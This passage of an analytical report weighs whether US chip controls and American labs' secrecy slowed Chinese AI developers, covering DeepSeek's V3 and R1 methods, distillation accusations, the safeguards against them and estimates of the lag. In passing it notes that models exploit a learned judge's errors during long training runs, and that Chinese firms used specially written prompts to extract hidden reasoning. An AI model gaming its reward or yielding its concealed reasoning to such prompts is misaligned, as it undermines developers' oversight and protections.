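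V3's competitors already shared keys and values among attention heads, an idea from 2019, so they used less memory than this comparison implies. Llama 3.1 405B uses 516 kilobytes per token and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B uses 328, which makes DeepSeek's actual advantage about five- to sevenfold.

DeepSeek introduced the method in its V2 model in May 2024. Two months later, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained the method's origin in a Chinese interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. A young researcher reviewing how attention mechanisms had evolved thought of designing an alternative, and a team spent months getting it to work. Liang did not mention chips in this account. The method mainly lowers the cost of running a model and would do so just as well on an H100.

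### Training with 8-bit numbers

Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers. Eight-bit numbers take up half the memory and can double the speed of the main calculations. But they cover a narrow range, so accommodating one unusually large value can mean scaling the others down until they round to zero. DeepSeek scales the numbers in small groups, such as 128 at a time, so that an outlier affects only its own group.

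DeepSeek's engineers also found that the chip kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products, which produced errors of nearly 2% in one test. They worked around this by moving the running total into more precise 32-bit registers after every 128 values. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers.

The precision problem comes from Nvidia's Hopper design, which the H100 and H800 share, so a company with H100s would have needed the same workaround. The report cites work on 8-bit training from as early as 2019, and Nvidia had supplied software for it before V3. According to Zhao and colleagues, nobody had released an open model trained this way at that scale, though companies that keep their methods private may have already done so internally.

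### DualPipe and custom communication code

The controls' clearest effect on V3 was that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training. This technique splits a single large calculation among the chips in a server, which then have to combine their results in every layer. Zhao and colleagues say they avoided it because the H800's limited links made it inefficient. DeepSeek instead divided the model's layers among 16 groups of chips and spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers.

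This arrangement can leave chips idle until the previous group finishes. DualPipe, DeepSeek's scheduling method, feeds small batches of data in from both ends of the chain, and each chip works on one batch while it sends and receives data for another. Communication took about as long as calculation, so overlapping the two could make a chip nearly twice as fast as doing them in turn.

DeepSeek's engineers wrote custom code to handle the traffic between chips, including parts in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips. Each token can go to experts on at most four servers. It crosses the slow network once per server, and NVLink then carries it to the right chips inside. The engineers also reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15%, for moving data.

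The traffic that DualPipe hides mostly crosses InfiniBand, which an H100 cluster would also have used, although Zhao and colleagues present these techniques as an adaptation to the H800's slower links. Judging by the technical report's figures, NVLink had capacity to spare. In practice it carried 160 gigabytes a second in each direction, 3.2 times as much as InfiniBand, so a token could reach 3.2 experts on each of four servers, or nearly 13 in total, without NVLink adding any delay. V3 uses only eight. With an H100's links at the same efficiency, a token could have reached about seven experts per server, so the scheme would have worked even better on the H100, which China couldn't buy.

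The controls pushed DeepSeek away from tensor parallelism and so made good communication software more valuable, but DeepSeek would have needed that software without them. Once the software existed, DeepSeek probably lost little computing time to the H800's weaker links, although getting to that point took its engineers a lot of effort.

| Technique | Answers the H800's slower links? | Useful on any chip? | Earlier related work | DeepSeek's version |
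|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | No, it adds traffic | Yes | 2017 | 2024 |
| Multi-head latent attention | No | Yes | 2019 | May 2024 |
| 8-bit training | No | Yes | 2019 | December 2024 |
| Training without tensor parallelism | Yes | Sometimes | 2018 | December 2024 |
| DualPipe | Partly | Yes | 2018–2023 | December 2024 |
| Custom communication code | Partly | Yes, on similar networks | 2021 | December 2024 |

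It is hard to tell from the dates whether the controls caused DeepSeek's efficiency gains, because the company was founded after the October 2022 controls and has no earlier record to compare its versions with. However, most of the underlying ideas are older than the controls and came from researchers with free access to chips.

### The argument from scarcity

Supporters of the causal claim can concede all this and still argue that a shortage of chips made DeepSeek work harder on ideas that others had only partly developed. Their best-known quotation comes from the July 2024 interview, in which Liang said that DeepSeek had never been short of money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

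He was describing what held DeepSeek back, in answer to a question about whether it planned to raise money. Elsewhere in the interview he explained its research differently. He said most Chinese companies copied the architecture of Meta's Llama models because they wanted to launch products quickly, whereas DeepSeek wanted to reach general intelligence and so needed architectures that achieved more with limited resources. He thought Chinese companies innovated too little because they lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people. He also estimated that the best Chinese methods needed twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones because of weaker model design and training, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. Lifting the chip ban would not have closed this fourfold gap, because it came from a lack of know-how.

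A stronger but less reliable statement comes from what looked like minutes and a transcript of a meeting between Liang and investors, which spread online in July 2026. In The Low Down's partial translation, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang tells investors that American laboratories have not learned to control costs "because they don't have to do it". Neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed the text. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended a funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by reports of his comments. That makes it likely that something genuine leaked, but it doesn't confirm particular sentences or figures.

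Even if the quotation is accurate, export controls are only one reason for the scarcity. DeepSeek was a young company with far less money than Google, and would have had fewer chips even without them. *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports from the minutes that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model on the scale of the largest American ones even if it spent all its new funding, more than $7 billion, on computing. The French company Mistral could buy whatever Nvidia chips it could pay for, and it still released an open mixture-of-experts model in December 2023, before DeepSeek published its own.

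### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Amodei argues that V3 was no cheaper than ordinary progress would predict, whereas it should have been if scarcity had given DeepSeek an unusual advantage. He guesses that better methods were cutting the cost of a given level of performance by a factor of about 4 a year, up from his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68. V3 appeared roughly a year after the American models he compares it with were trained, and he judges it worse than them by the equivalent of a factor of 2 in training cost. A model of V3's quality should then have cost 4 × 2 = 8 times less than those models, which would put V3 on the trend "at best".

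The conclusion depends on the assumed rate of improvement. Suppose, for illustration, that the American model cost $30 million. If methods improved fourfold a year, V3 should have cost about $3.8 million, so at $5.6 million it was somewhat expensive. At 2.8-fold, which matches the estimate that computing needs halve every eight months, the expected cost is $5.4 million and V3 is almost exactly on trend. At the old rate of 1.68-fold, the expected cost is $8.9 million and V3 is a bargain. In all three cases, V3's actual cost is within a factor of two of the expected cost, a small gap compared with the popular claim that it was built for a hundredth of the usual cost.

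Companies that faced no chip restrictions were also making their models cheaper. Amodei's example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost every benchmark and cost customers about a tenth as much. Prices are only a rough guide to a company's costs, but such a large drop makes it unlikely that American laboratories neglected efficiency. They had a strong reason to pursue it, since every saving let them train a better model on the same chips.

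Amodei's argument is compatible with the controls having pushed DeepSeek to work harder on efficiency. A company that began with something like the fourfold handicap Liang described would have had to improve faster than the trend just to catch up with it. But followers often improve faster because they can read what the leaders have published, so DeepSeek's fast catch-up does not by itself suggest that the controls were the cause. Amodei's argument does weaken the claim that the controls backfired, since DeepSeek reached about the same efficiency that its unrestricted competitors were achieving anyway.

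### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

Amodei also denies that DeepSeek was especially short of chips. High-Flyer had stockpiled 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, the generation before the H100. According to press reports, which he treats as uncertain, DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. (The H20 is a later export model that is worse for training but good for running finished models.) He guesses that leading American companies had only two or three times as many, and concludes that the controls were "not the main factor" behind DeepSeek's innovations.

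According to Zhang, the leaked minutes put DeepSeek's computing power in mid-2026 at the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. If so, the company had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 before that, a small fraction of the number reported earlier. Some of the difference may be because the earlier reports included chips that belonged to High-Flyer, or counted weak H20s as H100s. Liang also had a reason to stress the shortage, since he was explaining to investors why DeepSeek needed their money. Still, the figure of 50,000 now looks doubtful, as does Amodei's claim that DeepSeek was hardly more constrained than its American competitors.

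DeepSeek's H800s were legal when Nvidia sold them, and the company had probably received most of them before the October 2023 ban. V3 is therefore evidence about a mild restriction, under which a Chinese company could buy a chip almost as good as the best, and is little guide to how a laboratory would respond to a severe one. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that under later rules the performance gap between controlled chips and freely exportable ones reached 23.6 times, and that more recent policy changes could cut it to 3.54 times.

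There is also direct evidence that the controls held DeepSeek back. Zhao and colleagues describe a network design that could connect up to 16,384 chips, but say that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited them to just over 2,000. With the full network, a run of the same length would have had eight times the computing power. DeepSeek might have used it to train a larger V3 or test more ideas. Better methods would also have been more valuable, because each saving would have applied to eight times as many chips.

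Nobody can be sure whether DeepSeek would have looked for those methods without the chip controls. Google did much of the early work on mixture of experts when it had plenty of chips, so having plenty of chips does not rule out efficient design. But DeepSeek's communication software took skilled engineers a great deal of time, and with H100s and a larger cluster, some of them would probably have worked on something else. The controls most likely changed the direction of part of DeepSeek's research and reduced what the company could do with the results.

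### What a sixfold shortage is worth

Effective compute, or computing multiplied by efficiency, makes it possible to compare a shortage of chips with an advantage in methods. Suppose a leader has six times as much computing power as a follower, both use the same methods, and methods improve threefold a year. With no new chips, the follower reaches the leader's present level after t years, where

3ᵗ = 6, so t = log 6 / log 3 ≈ 1.6 years

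If methods improve threefold each year, a sixfold shortage of chips is equal to about 1.6 years of progress in methods. The figure is 2.6 years if methods only double each year, and 1.3 if they improve fourfold. At the threefold rate, the eightfold larger cluster that DeepSeek could not build was worth about 1.9 years of progress.

The leader keeps improving during those 1.6 years, so better methods narrow the gap only if the follower has them and the leader does not. Suppose the follower invents a technique that doubles efficiency. If it keeps the technique secret, its shortfall drops from sixfold to threefold, which is a lag of exactly one year. If it publishes the technique and the leader adopts it, both double their effective compute and the shortfall returns to sixfold. The leader gains more in absolute terms, because it applies the same improvement to six times as many chips.

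DeepSeek's papers describe all the techniques above, and the company has released much of the code. After V2 came out, a former OpenAI employee praised the paper and used its training setup for his own models, according to ChinaTalk. Amodei expected both American and Chinese laboratories to apply any of V3's innovations that they had not already found. Liang chose to publish because he thought secrecy gives only temporary protection and openness attracts good researchers. As a result, even if the controls did lead to new methods, the United States got them too.

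The example holds the follower's chips constant, which is too pessimistic for most laboratories. If the follower's computing power grows as its methods improve, so that its effective compute rises tenfold a year like the leaders', a sixfold shortage puts it log 6 / log 10, or about 0.8 years, behind. This can be roughly checked against the leaked minutes, according to which DeepSeek trailed the leading American companies by 12 to 18 months and had used about a twentieth of their computing power. At tenfold annual growth, a twentyfold shortage would mean a lag of log 20 / log 10 ≈ 1.3 years, or 16 months. The close match could be luck, because the figures are unconfirmed and the growth rate may not fit DeepSeek. But the figures give no sign that DeepSeek's methods were good enough to make up for its shortage of chips.

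### DeepSeek on Huawei chips

V3 was trained on Nvidia chips and ran on them afterwards. DeepSeek has since become more involved with Huawei and its Ascend processors. Training is more demanding than running a finished model because thousands of chips have to work in sync for weeks. Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers have managed to support models in use but still struggle with training.

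The project behind that headline shows how far they had got by June 2026. A Huawei-led team post-trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter version of DeepSeek's V4, adjusting all of its parameters. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) cites the Shenzhen government for the size of the cluster, about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. This was real training on a very large model, but pre-training, usually the most expensive stage, had already been done. Post-training took less than 0.2% of the chip-hours used to train V3. Post-training's share has since grown at many laboratories, so the comparison may understate what Huawei's chips achieved.

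On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released versions of its core software for Ascend chips, including its code for 8-bit calculations, communication between a model's experts and multi-head latent attention. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe an exchange in which Huawei supplies the hardware and DeepSeek, which "cannot buy the compute it needs", supplies demanding models and the engineers to make the chips useful. They expect DeepSeek to be running mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027.

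This software is a better example of innovation caused by the controls than anything in V3. If DeepSeek could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted, it would have little commercial reason to rewrite code that already worked on them. But much of the work recreates for Huawei chips what Chinese developers already had on Nvidia's, so it has done more for China's independence than for its position at the frontier of AI.

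DeepSeek had not given up on foreign chips either. According to ChinaTalk's reading of the leaked minutes in *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Huawei had allocated 16,000 Ascend 950s to DeepSeek, fewer than larger Chinese internet companies received. Liang reportedly said those companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", and that he was buying from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese supplier.

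Full training on Huawei chips is still a plan. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the Chinese financial newspaper STAR Market Daily reported in early November 2026, citing industry sources, that DeepSeek would train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, adds that the Ascend 950 would be the core training hardware, extending the partnership from running models to training them in full. If V5 appears on time and keeps pace with its American rivals, DeepSeek will have shown that it can do without Nvidia for training, the hardest part of the work. But that would not show whether the same engineers could have built a better model, or built it sooner, with the chips they were unable to buy.

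## What happened when American AI companies withheld their methods?

The most direct evidence about withholding AI know-how comes from American AI companies, which keep many of their best methods secret, even from one another. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the model that made "reasoning" models widely known. Such models write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI kept the training method secret and showed users only a summary of the chain of thought. Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 in mathematics and coding, and published its weights and training recipe.

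### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with an experiment called R1-Zero, which its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes. The engineers took V3-Base, the version of V3 before post-training, and gave it questions whose answers a program could check. For mathematics, the program compared the model's final answer with the known one. For coding, it ran the model's code against tests. Correct answers earned a reward regardless of the reasoning that led to them.

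The model made 16 attempts at each question. The training algorithm, called GRPO, scored each attempt against the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i. If four of the 16 attempts are correct and each earns a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the correct ones. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the question, so the questions must be hard but not impossible. GRPO also saved computing power compared with an older algorithm, which needed a second model of similar size to estimate these scores.

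R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model learned to write much longer chains of thought and to check its own work, although nobody had shown it how. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

To fix this, DeepSeek first trained R1 on a few thousand readable examples and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Next, it collected good answers for another round of ordinary training and finished with more reinforcement learning to make the model helpful and safe. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, only 1.9 percentage points more than R1-Zero, so the simple first experiment accounts for most of its mathematical skill.

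### Rediscovery, with a hint

DeepSeek already had much of what it needed. Its own researchers had published GRPO in 2024, before o1 came out, and other researchers had shown in 2022 that language models solve more problems when they write out their steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, also points to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math, which combined reinforcement learning with mathematical training data in 2024.

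OpenAI also gave a strong hint. According to the same survey, the document that accompanied o1 said the models were trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason using a chain of thought. For the laboratory in the earlier example, with ten ideas to test, this is like learning that one of them works and roughly which one.

OpenAI's hint alone was not enough to build a strong reasoning model. In *Enhancing Reasoning Abilities of Small LLMs with Cognitive Alignment* (2025), small models that other developers trained on R1's published outputs did much better than Marco-o1 and LLaMA-O1, two open reasoning models from before R1. DeepSeek had found details that the hint did not include, such as the value of checking final answers with fixed rules. It avoided using another neural network to judge the reasoning, because models in long training runs learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes.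 The Chinese company Moonshot published a similar approach for its Kimi k1.5 model in the same month as R1, which suggests that capable laboratories could develop the approach from information that was already public.

### Did DeepSeek copy o1's answers?

Some Chinese researchers trained models on o1's answers. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model.

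DeepSeek denies deliberately adding OpenAI's answers to V3-Base's training data. In its paper, the company says the data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, but that many of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek made R1's readable training examples from R1-Zero's solutions, which people and V3 edited.

DeepSeek also tested its method on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model released before o1. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. The original model could not have learned from o1, so the method evidently works without o1's answers. But GPT-4 had been public since 2023, so its output may already have been in the model's training data.

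In a September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek of using American models to train R1 and V3 from late 2024. The advisory's list of those models does not include o1. Most of the listed models, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, came out after R1's release in January 2025. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in late September 2025, after the "mid-2025" end of the period the agencies describe. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, so much of the list probably concerns those later versions. The list therefore provides little evidence of how DeepSeek found the original method.

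Other accusations date from before the advisory. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, cites a House committee's conclusion that DeepSeek "highly likely" copied from OpenAI's models for V3 and R1. It adds that V3 often told users it was ChatGPT. That would happen if DeepSeek had deliberately trained V3 on ChatGPT's answers, but also if, as DeepSeek says, V3 had picked them up from web pages in its training data.

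DeepSeek most likely worked out the method from its own earlier research and other public work, helped by OpenAI's hint. Answers from American models may have made V3-Base a better starting point, whether or not DeepSeek collected them deliberately. But OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought, so DeepSeek could not copy it, and R1-Zero made its largest gains by practising on questions with checkable answers.

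### What did OpenAI's secrecy achieve?

OpenAI's secrecy after it released o1 probably delayed DeepSeek by less than four months, because DeepSeek would have needed time to apply the method even if OpenAI had published it that day. V3, released in December 2024, already included skills from an R1-series model, so DeepSeek had a version of the method working within about three months of o1's release. But OpenAI must have developed its method some time before that release. By keeping both the method and the model to itself during those months, it denied DeepSeek even the hint that o1's release later gave.

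OpenAI's secrecy also affected American competitors. Mahmood notes that most American companies had not publicly reproduced o1's reasoning when R1 appeared. They learned how from a Chinese paper. By May 2025, *General-Reasoner* (2025) could compare its models with those of SimpleRL and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two projects that had used much the same training method as R1-Zero.

R1 may also make secrecy look less effective than it usually is, since people remember R1 because the secret did not last. If an American laboratory has a method that nobody else has found, outsiders may not know that the method exists, so successful secrecy rarely appears in the evidence.

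### What distillation passes on

A company that cannot learn another company's method can still learn from its product through distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of a more capable one. A developer might ask the stronger model a million questions, discard the poor answers and train its own model on the rest. Companies routinely distill their own models. Helen Toner told the Senate in April 2026, for example, that Google distills its faster Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models.

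Toner is interim director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) explains that distillation can let a company speed up or skip parts of training, mainly by supplying training data. It can't be used to take a whole model, because the original model's answers don't contain its weights or reveal how its developers built it. The copying company still needs a strong model of its own, as well as chips and engineers.

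Still, answers can be very valuable if they include the reasoning. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on R1's solutions and applied reinforcement learning directly to another model of the same size. The model trained on R1's solutions scored 72.6% on the AIME, below R1's own score, while the other scored 47.0%. A small model can thus gain more from a stronger model's solutions than from reinforcement learning alone. Companies therefore have reason to hide their models' chains of thought. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that Chinese companies have used specially written prompts to get at this hidden reasoning.

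Distillation therefore gives a target some of a method's results without the method. Those results can be enough to sell a competitive product, but they help less in developing the next one. The Shanghai researchers who used o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. If they are right, blocking distillation would slow Chinese companies at first but encourage them to do more research of their own.

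Secret methods also leak through theft. Toner cites a 2023 breach in which an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how it develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets, many of them about Google's AI chips.

### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported Chinese distillation of their models in early 2026. Anthropic gave the most detail. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million.

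In the September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI also name Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and judge that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. They describe distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. Operators reportedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and used grey-market resellers, known as transfer stations, to get around the American companies' ban on Chinese users. Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop its models' reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

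Billions of tokens is little compared with the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, but post-training needs much less data. DeepSeek trained its own small reasoning models on about 800,000 examples from R1, and Anthropic's count of 16 million exchanges is 20 times that. Even if most of the exchanges were useless, the rest could have made a real difference to post-training. They could not have replaced pre-training, so "core" seems too strong.

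China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) quote the ministry describing distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, sometimes on Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for acting against Chinese companies. Chen and Li also complain that the advisory provided no evidence. The advisory names models, companies and methods of access, but does not show how the agencies know about them. The ministry defended distillation in general but did not really address the fake accounts.

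Reuters offers some independent evidence. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. The government documents encourage distillation, mainly to make AI cheap enough for factories, but contain no instruction to copy American models. The documents Reuters reviewed show that the practice is common, but not how much of Chinese companies' progress depends on it.

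A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner also thinks that distillation clearly helps but is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies can follow so quickly. She calls their scientists and engineers "genuinely innovative". American researchers later copied R1's method, which supports that description.

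### Does a steady lag prove copying?

Mahmood also points out that since early 2025 the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones on an index of overall capability. He thinks independent research would not produce such a regular gap, but copying would, if Chinese companies distil each new American model and release their own version a few months later.

A steady lag does not require copying, however. Suppose that a follower always has a quarter of the leader's effective compute and that both grow tenfold a year. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

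log 4 / log 10 ≈ 0.6 years

or about seven months. The lag stays at seven months for as long as the ratio and the growth rate stay the same, even if the follower never sees the leader's models. Open publication would also produce a regular lag if Chinese laboratories took a similar time to apply each new idea, and so would rediscovery after each American demonstration.

Mahmood could reply that a follower with far fewer chips needs some way to improve its methods as fast as the leader does. Distillation may well be one way, but published research may be another, and an overall score can't separate their effects.

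More detailed evidence could show whether Chinese models are catching up mainly by copying American ones. If they are, they should catch up fastest on abilities that show in a model's answers, such as writing code, and more slowly on qualities that don't, such as low running costs. They should also repeat the particular mistakes of the American models they learned from. And their lag should grow when American companies make distillation harder, as they did in 2026.

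### Z.AI's delayed model

The September advisory recommended that American companies watch for accounts that run day and night or reach their limits as soon as they open. It also suggested giving suspected copiers less detailed reasoning, or moving them to a weaker model without telling them. These measures can hurt a copier more than a ban, because the copier may train on poor answers before it notices. They can also affect honest customers by mistake, as Toner warned.

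By November 2026 the safeguards against distillation seem to have had some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, the roughly three-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards. Z.AI hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the new American rule on rented computing could push the release into early 2027 or later.

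On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4 instead. It is based on GLM-5, an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and the company says it performs like models with two to three trillion. Data normally passes through each layer of a language model once, but in GLM-5.4 it passes through 28 of the layers twice, and the second pass refines the result of the first. This adds computation without adding parameters.

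Researchers had tried reusing layers as early as 2018. According to *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Z.AI says its new step was to adapt a model it had already trained, because models that reused layers from the start of training had done worse than ordinary ones for the same amount of computing. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, this brought a noticeable improvement and raised the training cost by about 10%.

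Running layers twice saves memory but takes more calculation, which is a drawback for a company short of chips. GLM-5.4 also tends to reason for too long. In one benchmark reported in Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*, it took 431 minutes, compared with 109 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and used about 15 times as many tokens.

GLM-5.5 provides some evidence of delay, but it comes from only one anonymous source. The model was only weeks late by late November, and a three-trillion-parameter model could easily run late for other reasons. Nobody has separated the effect of the safeguards from the effect of the shortage of computing power.

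GLM-5.4 is evidence of inventive effort, but the safeguards did not necessarily induce that effort. Z.AI must have started testing the design well before November. A new architecture also doesn't replace the training data that distillation provides. It is a more natural response to having too few chips for training and running a much larger model. If the safeguards did induce extra effort, it would more likely be in how Z.AI produces its own training data, where outsiders would have trouble seeing it.

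Both effects may therefore be present, but neither means that withholding methods backfired. It would backfire only if the work on GLM-5.4 brought Z.AI to the level of GLM-5.5 sooner than easy distillation would have. If GLM-5.4 does match models of two to three trillion parameters, Z.AI may already have recovered some of the lost time.

### Chinese companies' openness

Chinese companies have responded to American secrecy and the shortage of chips partly by sharing more with one another. DeepSeek published its method for training R1, and *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) later gave a fuller account in *Nature*. The release included the weights of R1-Zero, R1 and several smaller models, and samples of the data.

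Rediscovery helps the country as a whole more when laboratories publish what they find. In the earlier example of six laboratories that would each need 24 months on average to find a method, the first succeeds after about four months. If it publishes, the other five get the method immediately; otherwise they can each expect to search for another 24 months, because their failures so far have not improved their chances.

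*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examines whether American restrictions encouraged this openness. It counts forks, the copies of a software project that developers make to change it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks of language-model projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project, compared with 0.012 for American ones. After the 2022 chip controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save computing power.

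The rise is only about one extra fork a week for every seven projects, and policy events can coincide with other news. For instance, the American government issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before DeepSeek released R1. Jin and colleagues claim to have found only an association. They also note that both governments favoured open-source AI before the chip controls. A company trying to catch up also has commercial reasons to give models away, because free models attract users and outside developers.

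Anyone can use what Chinese companies publish, including American companies that withhold their own methods. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers use open Chinese models at broadly similar rates. Any extra research that American secrecy prompts in China can therefore also help American companies, as with DeepSeek's efficiency techniques, while those companies keep their own discoveries private. Openness may speed up Chinese AI without narrowing its gap with the United States.

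This openness may not last. Z.AI released GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after the model's launch, under a stricter licence than before. GLM-5.4 was available only to paying subscribers at launch, and Z.AI has promised to release its weights after a safety review but has given no date. China's proposed export licences for AI methods could also discourage sharing, despite the exceptions for open releases.

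### Announcing a discovery without the method

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies are not publishing their methods or saying exactly when they made the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

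Other laboratories can still learn a good deal from the statement. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so there is no point in looking for mistakes in particular programs. They do not affect the new American post-quantum standards, which rules out another large area. Two companies separately found them with AI models, which suggests that a third could as well. A laboratory that had thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that such weaknesses existed can now be nearly certain, which makes a search about ten times as attractive.

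The companies had good reason to reveal this much, because banks, governments and others who rely on the affected cryptography need time to replace it and would be less likely to hurry without a public warning. *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*, a report from the Czech public broadcaster ČT24, cites the American news site Axios on the problem of how to warn the public without causing panic or helping those who want to misuse AI. The companies acknowledge that "American labs are not the only research labs".

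The announcement gives rivals less to work with than o1 did. Anyone could question o1 and study its answers, but outsiders can't use the unreleased models or see the weaknesses those models found. The announcement therefore comes closer to testing how much a hint alone helps rivals. The result may never become public, because a foreign laboratory that finds the same weaknesses could have strong reasons not to disclose them.

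## How much time does denial buy, and what is that time worth?

Most published estimates put the best Chinese AI models between two and ten months behind the best American ones. The estimates vary because people compare different models, rely on different tests and date a model's arrival differently. None measures how much of the lag American restrictions caused.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

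The longest record comes from Epoch AI, which combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026.

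*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent reading, from 3 December. It uses the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which keeps a common scale over time. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights came out to the first day a publicly available proprietary model scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Its weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level.

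By 3 December Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days, simply because another 29 days had passed. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better model comes out, so it looks much worse just before a release than just after. Raschka compares open-weight models with proprietary ones, not China with the United States, so the result is relevant to China only because the leading open-weight model is Chinese.

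Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, whose tests change from version to version. In September the best open model was three points behind the leader, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. After a revision of the index and several American releases, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, a gap of 18 points. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts the gap at 11 to 12 points. Part of the apparent change since September came from new tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one that measures how often a model makes things up. Points on this index are therefore a poor guide to how many months China is behind.

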